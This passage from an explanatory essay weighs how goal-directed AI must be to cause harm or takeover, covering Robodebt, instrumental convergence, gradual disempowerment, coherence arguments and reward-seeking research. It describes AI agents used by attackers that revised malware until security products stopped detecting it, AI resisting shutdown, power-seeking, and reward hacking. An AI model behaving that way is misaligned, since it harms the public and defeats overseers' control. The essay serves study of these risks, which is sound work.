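*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more targeted experiment that did change attitudes. Raising or lowering the number of hostile partisan posts in people's feeds on X for about ten days moved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. That effect is small for one person, but a platform applies a change in ranking to all its users at once.

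There is good evidence that ranking affects what people see and how long they stay, and some evidence that it affects how they feel. None of these experiments tested whether training selects for systems that change their users. That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from theory and simulations, so recommenders are weaker evidence of large-scale harm than Robodebt.

### Goals supplied by people

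A system can also do great harm because the person using it has a harmful goal. In a discussion of whether people will build goal-directed AI, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that people want AI to help them achieve their goals. This is a reason to expect the person and the AI together to be goal-directed, but the AI need not be goal-directed by itself.

In Shah's example, a person decides each day what an AI should do, and the AI plans only for that day. Together they could work towards a distant outcome for years, even though the AI never pursues anything beyond each day's plan. Shah doesn't consider this arrangement safe, because very powerful optimisation over even a single day is probably dangerous. He also thinks that if an AI were much more intelligent than its user, the user would probably do best to delegate most decisions to it. The AI could then look mostly goal-directed.

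Some recent crimes have involved this division of labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its Claude models for espionage, fraud, surveillance and other purposes. In the cyber operations, people typically chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen, while AI agents did much of the work in between.

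One espionage group, which Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state activity, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It used AI at every stage, and its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents revised it until the products no longer detected it.

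Anthropic also disrupted criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Some of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Members of the collective got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

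The lasting goals in these cases, gathering intelligence and making money, belonged to people, so the cases show that harm on this scale doesn't require a persistent goal in the AI. But the agents worked through many steps towards assigned goals and found some of the means themselves, so we can't conclude that such harm is possible without any goal-directedness. Agents that went beyond their instructions would raise a further problem.

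It is harder to establish how much of the harm came from AI. Anthropic says that each of several campaigns would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and criminals were searching the internet for weakly protected data before they had AI. It can also be hard to take a tool away from its user. One attacker kept working for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim.

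Such harm could include mass killing, and its scale depends on what the user wants and how competent the tool is. If a user seized power with the help of AI, however, it would not be an AI takeover, because a person would end up in control.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where the law gives them little.

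If AI could do these jobs better and more cheaply, each organisation would have a reason to replace people. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a government might fear falling behind a rival state. Each decision could be sensible by itself, but together they would leave people with less labour, tax or cooperation to withhold, and so less power to object. The losses could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could eventually become irreversible, even if no AI system sought power or coordinated with others to take it.

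One objection is that people would still own the companies and could still vote. A shareholder doesn't need to work for a company to profit from it, and a pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's. The reply is that property and voting rights last only as long as institutions uphold them, and they might have less reason to do so for people they didn't need. Many people also own very little. How far rights depend on economic usefulness is uncertain, since many countries protect citizens who don't work.

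Another objection is that gradual disempowerment would require AI that was badly aligned with its users, because AI that did what they wanted would help prevent it. Such AI could warn people, explain which policies would preserve human influence and help them agree on those policies. But an assistant that faithfully serves one company may help it automate faster than its competitors. People's interests can still conflict when they have good advice, and they often fail to solve shared problems that they understand well.

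The Industrial Revolution is also some reason to doubt the argument, because machines replaced a great deal of human labour, yet in many countries incomes rose and the right to vote spread. Defenders of the argument answer that those machines left people with work that only people could do, and AI might not. No earlier technology could substitute for people in nearly everything, so past cases can't settle the disagreement.

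The AI systems in this scenario do have goals, which is the most important difficulty in using it to judge how much goal-directedness harm requires. A system that runs a company well enough to displace its managers must competently pursue profit, or something like it, for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require an AI that seeks power, but it does require many systems that pursue assigned goals. Still, theirs is the only mechanism considered so far that could end in takeover, with people unable to regain control even if they wanted to.

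### Whether a system without goals is easier to stop

People who worry mainly about strongly goal-directed AI can reasonably reply to most of these cases that a system without goals doesn't resist being switched off or look for ways around a fix. An AI that strongly pursued an outcome might do both, because it couldn't secure that outcome after a shutdown. Damage from a goalless system should therefore end once people notice it and decide to act.

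Knight's failure largely supports the reply. The staff first tried a fix that made matters worse, but only because they had misunderstood the fault. Nothing in the router counteracted their efforts, and the episode lasted less than an hour.

Robodebt's software was as easy to stop as Knight's router. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, yet it continued for almost three more years. The overview in Tasmanian Times and the summary by the Attorney-General's Department record a series of warnings and what officials did about them.

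| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | In 2015, the proposal to Cabinet omits averaging and states that no new law is necessary |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and criticise those who complain |
| February and March 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, asks for the legal advice | Officials withhold the 2014 advice, then hand it over with a false explanation |
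| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful | The department does not appeal and keeps using averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors send draft advice that averaging is not permissible | Officials leave the advice in draft and do not act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

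The Ombudsman, who had been misled, published a report in April 2017 that did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers and officials then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was legal. The department also commissioned a review from the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers. The review was critical, and the Commission inferred that the department's head had decided the consultants should not deliver it.

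The people behind Robodebt hid information from an overseer, continued after an adverse ruling and used an inspection to defend the scheme. People fear that a power-seeking AI might do these things, but Robodebt's calculation could be done in a spreadsheet. Ministers wanted savings, officials wanted to please ministers, and some later had their own conduct to defend. Shah's point applies here too, because the persistent goal belonged to the institution that used the software. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and concluded that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms, because the harms arise from social power as well as technology.

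The espionage case also counts against the reply. Defenders did apply a fix by detecting the malicious software, but the AI agents found a way around it because their user had set them up to do so. A system can get around fixes like this without any desire to survive if someone assigns it the task of keeping an operation going.

The reply is still right that an AI with goals of its own could be harder to stop. Robodebt's defenders were people, who could disagree with one another, give evidence and obey a court. The software contributed nothing to their defence and could not have noticed the lawsuits or prepared for them. Once the government gave in, officials could change the rules and refund the money. An AI determined to continue might conceal evidence more skilfully than the officials did, and might not stop when a court ordered its operators to switch it off.

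To make such institutions easier to challenge, the Commission recommended a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them. The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

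Robodebt ended because of pressure from outside the departments that ran it. Two welfare recipients took their cases to the Federal Court, and the government's senior lawyer advised that it could not defend the method. The department had also been able to bring in large numbers of temporary staff when the online system failed to cope. Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to reverse than Robodebt, because by then people might have lost both the power to overrule an automated institution and the ability to run it without the machines.

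## The case that takeover needs strong and lasting goals

When the Australian government ended Robodebt, the software did nothing to keep the scheme going. Many researchers who worry about AI takeover think this is typical of systems without strong goals, and that people can usually recover from the damage such systems do. They think people are likely to permanently lose control only to a system that makes plans, sticks to them and seeks power.

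Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to defeat the people containing it. A power-seeking AI would be trying to defeat them, and might be more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky similarly locates the danger in competent AI rather than in AI that makes mistakes. A system that steers events well can adjust to obstacles, including attempts to stop it.

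According to the argument for expecting AI takeover, power is useful for many goals, and a capable planner will notice this. People are an obstacle to the system because they need many of the same resources and can switch it off. If the system is capable enough, it will overcome them.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He expected advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed a similar idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The subgoals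 he listed are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. The goal has nothing to do with money, but money would pay for research assistants and for computers to search for proofs. The AI would also expect to prove fewer theorems if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both. An AI whose goal was to do nothing would have less reason to seek money or prevent such changes, so these incentives would arise from a wide range of goals but not all of them.

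Self-improvement is one of the more doubtful items on Bostrom's list. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals.

OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the other team, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary case of an AI discovering that resources are useful, though he says it isn't clear how much the agents were planning.

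Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is a reply to the hope that a very intelligent system would see that taking power from people is wrong. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a system with a richer kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and might give up destructive ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large populations and never reconsidered.

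The argument also assumes that more power for AI means less for people, which isn't always true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one friend could be sure of getting the pizza they wanted only if the others couldn't prevent it. An AI would be in a similar position if it wanted something that people opposed.

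Bales and colleagues give three reasons why an AI that tried to take over might succeed. AI systems could become far more capable than any person, there could be very many of them because software is easy to copy, and people might voluntarily give them power, for example by letting them control military drones.

### What a system needs in order to seek power

Carlsmith names three conditions that a system must meet before its power-seeking becomes a serious concern:

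- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people and the real world.

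A system that lacks any one of these is much less likely to take over. AlphaGo plans well, but its model of the world is a Go board, so it can't consider what would happen if someone tried to switch it off. Carlsmith thinks some driverless cars also plan without strategic awareness. A language model might describe the uses of power well but never draw on that knowledge to choose its own actions. And a system that planned to seize power but had no advanced capability would probably fail.

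The AI researcher Richard Ngo divides goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which comes in degrees. The argument for takeover relies on all six.

| Trait | What it means | Why it matters for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system understands that it is part of the world and affects it | It has to see that people could switch it off or change it |
| Planning | It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | Gaining power over people would probably take many steps |
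| Consequentialism | It judges plans by their outcomes | Power is useful as a means to an outcome |
| Scale | Its choices take account of effects far away and far in the future | A small or brief goal rarely requires much power |
| Coherence | It is united behind the plan it thinks best | Otherwise it might abandon or undermine its own plan |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plans as circumstances change | People would respond to what it did |

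The scale of a system's goals most distinguishes takeover from smaller harms. The Uber car in Tempe had some flexibility because it continually revised its plans, but those plans covered only the next stretch of road.

Carlsmith's three conditions do not require long-term goals, although he considers systems with such goals the most dangerous. In a 2025 essay, he explicitly requires that the system care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it, and that it be coherent enough to carry out its plan. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of his requirements, though he finds the time horizon harder to judge.

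The traits Ngo describes matter most for an AI that wants power as a means to something else. He notes that an AI could also want power for its own sake, or receive it from people without aiming for it, as in gradual disempowerment. He doubts that human history shows that takeover needs very long plans. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone working towards it for centuries, because many individuals extended their own influence a little, for example by inventing a slightly better tool. Many AI systems with modest ambitions might do the same. A deliberate takeover by a single system probably requires a grand and lasting goal, but other kinds of takeover may not.

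### How long a goal has to last

A simple calculation shows why time matters. Suppose that a resource costs an AI 10 units of effort to acquire and then returns 1 unit at every step of its task. The net gain is the number of steps remaining minus 10:

| Steps remaining | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | −5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 90 |

The resource is worth acquiring only when more than 10 steps remain. An AI with a five-step task has no reason to acquire it, even though having it would help.

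An impatient AI might not acquire power even for a very long task. If power returns one unit per step and the AI values each step 10 percent less than the one before, an endless series of returns is worth only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units, and any finite series is worth less. The AI therefore has no net gain if acquiring power uses up 10 units or more.

Grace uses this kind of reasoning to question how many AI systems would want to take over. A person who cares most about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time raising money to invest in playing better. Similarly, an AI has reason to transform the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. Grace notes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI with very long-term goals. She also thinks it is unclear whether training an AI on short tasks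 would give it long-term goals. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* gives the example of an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes, which has no reason to take over the world if doing so would take longer.

One reply is that people will want AI to do longer tasks. Carlsmith's examples include managing someone's retirement savings and helping a company grow over five years. He expects competition to push companies towards automating more of this work, though he accepts that many useful tasks are short and that there is no strong commercial case for AI with unlimited time horizons. But long-term goals could also arise by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

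Another reply is that gaining power may take little effort. If acquiring the resource in the calculation used up half a unit instead of 10, the system would recover that at the first step. Carlsmith observes that most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. More capable systems could find more easy ways to gain power. A fast system can also take many more steps in an hour than a slow one, so a time limit that is safe today might not be safe later.

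A short task gives an AI little reason to build up power but may still give it a reason to avoid interruption. An AI told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off, and staying on for five minutes may take almost no effort.

To be "lasting" enough for takeover, a goal must persist for longer than it takes the system to gain power and benefit from it. A five-year assignment could be long enough, even though the goal ends with the assignment.

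### Whether the argument proves enough

Money helps with almost everything a person wants, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate three claims:

- *Goal realisation*: certain things, such as money and power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
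- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for expecting AI takeover depends on catastrophic goal pursuit. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of catastrophic goal pursuit do not establish a claim this strong. An agent can have several goals at once, and it may refuse to sacrifice the others to gain power that would help with one.

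One common defence is that training may give AI systems goals that people don't want. Thorstad agrees that this happens. For example, researchers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he points out that an AI's goals could be slightly wrong, such as valuing green tea a little too highly, without making it dangerous. To want to take over, an AI would have to see very little wrong with disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway.

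Thorstad also thinks that language models understand people too well to make the cruder mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says about an imaginary case may differ from what it would do if it had the means. Carlsmith had already argued that the main difficulty is getting an AI to pursue what people want, and that an AI could fully understand what they want without pursuing it.

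Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns which options would be best for most possible goals. In a simplified version, an AI can either shut down or carry on and choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best for its goal, there is a 75 percent chance that carrying on is better than shutting down.

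Thorstad has three objections to using such theorems to predict takeover:

- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people, and the theorem does not connect the two.
- The result depends on how one counts the outcomes. Suppose that designers replace shutdown with nine harmless states, in which the AI does nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, it would prefer one of those nine with a probability of 9 in 12, which is also 75 percent. If it would regard all nine as much the same as shutdown, the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.
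- Training does not pick goals at random. A man who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her isn't merely lucky that his preferences are not the other way round.

These objections expose a gap in the argument, but they don't show that AI won't seek power. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* reaches a more mixed conclusion, that even an AI with random desires would have some bias towards leaving less to chance and keeping its desires as they are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming random goals by treating people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

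Tarsney gives the best available answer, although he was replying to earlier work by Thorstad. He defines power by the range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Power is useful for every goal in the limited sense that gaining options without losing any can't leave an agent in a worse position to achieve its goal, because it can still choose whatever it would have chosen before.

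However, many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 percent, with the other three equally likely. The table compares the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
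| Finds three outcomes good and one bad | 100% | 83% |
| Finds one outcome good and three bad | 33% | 50% |

The easily pleased agent does better in position A, and the hard-to-please one does better in position B. We can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing its goals, so we often can't predict much about its behaviour from the fact that power is useful.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could serve any goal better, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power. It predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more power is risky.

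The lower an AI's chance of taking over successfully, the more strongly it must want what takeover would bring for an attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continuing to cooperate at 90. It gains by attempting takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. An AI with a much stronger desire for what takeover would bring might value cooperation at only 20, and it would gain from an attempt at any chance above 20 percent.

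If success were almost certain, even the AI with the weaker desire would have reason to try. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that early writing on AI risk often assumed this kind of situation, with one AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI could also choose a method that didn't violate its scruples. Where takeover is difficult, he thinks we need to examine an AI's motives and alternatives in much more detail.

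Takeover therefore requires a stronger goal when it is harder to achieve. An AI opposed by capable people and other AI systems would need a stronger desire for power than one that faced little opposition. But Carlsmith points out that those other AI systems might also stop following instructions or cooperate against people.

AI takeover would be worth preventing even if it were unlikely. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Thorstad's critique is a good reason not to treat takeover as the natural result of building intelligent agents, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk.

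### Harms below takeover

People who hold this view can accept that AI without strong goals does serious harm. Bales and colleagues call deaths caused by driverless cars tragic, but distinguish them from a global catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town could die. But the AI doesn't break into other computers to get more processing power, and it doesn't resist when engineers try to remove it. Carlsmith argues that such harm is easier to limit, because the system has only the power it already had and won't resist losing it. He finds it hard to see why people wouldn't notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

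This reasoning is more convincing for takeover than for mid-sized harms. An AI given control of weapons or a country's electricity grid could kill a great many people without gaining more power. Robodebt also shows that people may notice a problem and fail to correct it for years.

An AI could also seek some power without coming close to takeover. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions. In his main argument, Carlsmith counts power-seeking as high-impact if AI systems together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, a thousand times the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53. A failed attempt to gain power could therefore be a catastrophe under that law and still fall far short of takeover.

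If takeover needs strong and lasting goals, giving AI systems shorter tasks and less knowledge of their own situation could make it less likely. But these limits would not have helped the Uber car recognise a pedestrian or stopped Robodebt's unlawful income averaging. Preventing those harms takes better testing, closer supervision and institutions that respond to complaints.

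## The case that weakly goal-directed systems may stay safe

If takeover requires strong and lasting goals, the world might avoid it because most AI systems have weaker ones. Grace thinks this could happen even if nobody aimed for it. The usual case for AI risk relies on three forces to make advanced systems goal-directed: customers want such systems, inconsistent systems have a reason to become more consistent, and training may produce goals that nobody intended. Grace accepts that these forces may exist, but objects that nobody has shown how strong they are, or how strong they would have to be to cause a disaster.

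### Weak pseudo-agents

A utility maximiser, at the far end of Grace's thermostat scale, has a reason to control anything that affects the outcome it favours. Two maximisers can therefore conflict even if their goals seem compatible. If one wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they would probably compete for energy if either project could fail for lack of it.

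A system can also make an outcome more likely without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace uses the term pseudo-agent for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser, which includes people and every real machine. Her argument concerns weak pseudo-agents, which greatly raise the chance of some useful outcome but resemble maximisers even less than people do. For example, they might not look for new ways to get the outcome, or change themselves to pursue it more consistently.

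She imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes. One rule might move it north when its body is in the hallway, and another might raise its hands to its waist when it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. Designers could choose the rules so that the house nearly always ends up tidy, but the machine would not compare different ways of tidying. It would never try to stop the owner from buying more things. It would have no tendency to become more goal-directed, because none of its reflexes would lead it to consider changing itself.

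In ordinary use, it may be impossible to tell a machine that plans from one that doesn't. Shah gives the example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The first works out the best move from the rules, and the second looks up each move in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making rows of three and loses.

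A weak pseudo-agent's inflexibility makes it unlikely to seize power but also prone to accidents. A tidying machine with a rule for picking up blankets might pick up one with a baby inside. Its designers couldn't write a rule for every case, because if 30 features of a house matter and each has two possible states, there are about a billion (2³⁰) combinations. A useful machine would therefore have to learn rules that work in new situations. It might do so with a large set of overlapping reflexes, but it might also learn to work out which actions lead to a tidy house, which would make it a planner whether or not its designers intended that.

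Weak pseudo-agents can still be complex. Grace describes a possible future in which AI systems trade shares, make films, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system makes strategic plans and forecasts how the business will develop. It behaves like a person trying to run a profitable company, so it does not invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

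### The unknown danger line

Even if some force makes AI systems more goal-directed, it may be too weak, or too strongly opposed by other forces, to make them dangerous. To predict a disaster, we would need to know how much more goal-directed such forces will make AI systems within a given time and how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous, but nobody has measured either.

This is a good objection to the claim that building useful AI will obviously lead to disaster. But it isn't evidence that AI systems will stay below the level of goal-directedness needed to cause harm, since we don't know where that level is and can't assume it is far off.

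The threshold for dangerous goal-directedness probably also depends on a system's abilities, what it has access to and the opposition it faces, so Grace's question has no single answer. Because an easier takeover requires a weaker desire for power, a degree of goal-directedness that is safe in today's systems might not be safe in more capable ones. Giving a system access to money, computers or weapons could also lower the threshold. Smaller harms may not require any goal-directedness, as with Robodebt.

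### Economic demand

Goal-directed systems are valuable because they take over the work of deciding what to do. A system without goals might do almost the same intellectual work, but a person would have to work out what the objective required and ask for each part. Suppose a shop owner wants more customers. With a text generator, she has to decide to advertise, ask for a slogan, choose one and work out where to place it. With a goal-directed system, she could hand over a budget and ask for more customers, without knowing anything about advertising.

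Such a system might also produce an idea that no person would. Shah mentions move 37, an unexpected move that AlphaGo made in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo could surpass human players partly because it searched for ways to win instead of only copying their moves.

Grace replies that the same freedom causes side effects. The shop owner wants more customers, but she also wants to keep her good name, obey the law and make a profit, and she may not mention all of this. A system that pursued her request very hard might send spam or offer ruinous discounts. If strong goal-directedness is as dangerous as people who fear takeover believe, milder problems of this kind should deter buyers of AI systems long before a catastrophe. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

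The following invented figures, in thousands of dollars a year, show how this could limit demand.

| Goal-directedness | Value of the work | Cost of side effects to the buyer | Buyer's net gain | Cost of side effects to others | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 2 | 38 | 3 | 35 |
| Medium | 70 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| High | 90 | 45 | 45 | 100 | −55 |

The buyer chooses the medium system, even though society as a whole would be better off with the low one. Grace expects real buyers to follow the same pattern. They will probably want more goal-directedness than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm, but she sees no reason to think they will want a very high degree of it.

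Her reasoning depends on buyers noticing the side effects, so it works well for a system that annoys customers every week but less well if the side effects are rare or delayed, or if a system causes serious trouble only once it is capable enough to succeed. Progress in making AI do what people want would also weaken the disincentive. In the table, if better training cut the buyer's side-effect cost for the high system from 45 to 15, the buyer's net gain would rise to 75 and the buyer would choose that system, even though its effects on other people might not have improved.

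In 2022 Grace also described, as a possibility and not a forecast, how the world might look if the forces turned out to be too weak to matter. Most demand would be for systems like GPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's text and image generators of the time, which transform an input in a known way without pursuing a goal. Many vaguely agentic systems would exist and cause little trouble, and the few systems at least as agentic as people would be a small part of the economy.

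The leading AI companies now sell agents that accept a task, plan how to do it, use tools and keep going after a setback, so customers evidently do want to delegate strategy. The espionage agents that rewrote malicious software until security products no longer detected it were looking for new ways to reach an outcome, which a weak pseudo-agent would not do.

Grace's claim that customers want only a limited amount of goal-directedness is harder to judge. Coding agents commonly ask for permission before running certain commands, which suggests buyers worry about side effects. But these requests limit an agent's autonomy rather than how hard it pursues the task, and users can often switch them off. Strong demand for agents does not show that anyone wants an AI with lasting goals of its own either, because most agents work on tasks that users assign.

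### Coherence arguments

The mathematics of consistent choice gives another reason to expect stronger goals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few rules, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One rule is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that, according to coherence arguments, an agent that breaks such rules is following a dominated strategy. This means that some other strategy never does worse and, in at least one situation, is certain to do better.

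Grace has an example of preferences that break the rules. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose that it will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and will swap fruits it values equally for nothing. A trader who finds it holding an apple can offer these swaps:

1. A pear for the apple, for one cent.
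2. An orange for the pear, for one cent.
3. A banana for the orange, for nothing.
4. An apple for the banana, for one cent.

The system has an apple again but is three cents poorer. It would have done better to refuse every swap, and the trader can repeat the process until the system runs out of money. A capable AI might notice these losses and make its preferences consistent. On this argument, it would become more like a utility maximiser and so more dangerous.

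Shah objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is coherent if its utility function assigns 1 to that exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. Even the system with the fruit is coherent if it values the swapping. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the reasoning: coherence arguments rule out no behaviour, so they don't rule out behaviour without a goal, and a coherent system need not be goal-directed.

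*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. There is a connection if we assume that a system cares about things like fruit or money rather than the exact history of its own movements. A system that wants money can't be doing its best if it gives money away forever for nothing. But that assumption already includes much of the goal-directedness, so the mathematics can't show that an intelligent system must have goals.

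Before she wrote her list of counterarguments, Grace defended a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She replied to Shah that coherence arguments do imply some pressure toward goal-directedness. A system that already has weak goals does worse by its own standards when its choices conflict, so it has a reason to reform itself. In the discussion that followed, the two largely agreed. Shah accepted that the argument makes sense for such systems, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. Grace thought the pressure probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals.

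Her later doubt is about where the reforms would lead. Suppose the system with the fruit notices that it prefers oranges to pears, pears to apples, and apples to bananas, but values bananas and oranges equally. It tries to fix this contradiction by valuing oranges and pears equally, and leaves its other preferences alone. Its preferences are still contradictory, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas.

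Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. The trader can still lead the system through a circle of trades, though each round now costs it two cents instead of three. She suspects that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but she isn't sure. If a system makes a long series of small repairs while its preferences are still incoherent, they might not lead it to pursue any sensible goal.

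The pressure toward coherence also depends on circumstances. An inconsistent system loses nothing if nobody offers it trades that exploit its inconsistency, and the tidying machine couldn't correct itself even if it did lose. Its developers could, since a company has good reason to fix an AI that wastes money, but they would probably fix only the inconsistencies that caused losses. Of the three forces, coherence gives the least reason to expect dangerous AI soon.

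### What training rewards

Developers now train leading models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader, often automatic, scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Grace guessed in 2022 that the training methods of the time produced something more like the reflex machine than a maximiser. She added that she didn't really know and that the systems that existed then weren't the concern.

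Training can produce bad behaviour without producing a goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would score highly and acts accordingly. His example of pure reward-hacking is a well-known AI that played a boat-racing game and learned to spin in circles collecting points. It had no concept of a reward and was only repeating behaviour that training had reinforced. A reward-seeker might behave perfectly because it expects the grader to catch any cheating. Unlike the boat-racing AI, which is a weak pseudo-agent with a bad habit, it is pursuing an outcome and could change its methods.

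Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning creates reward-seekers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They trained it further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, that treated a claim about the grader as true. Stating the claim in the prompt might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved it or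 recognised a test.

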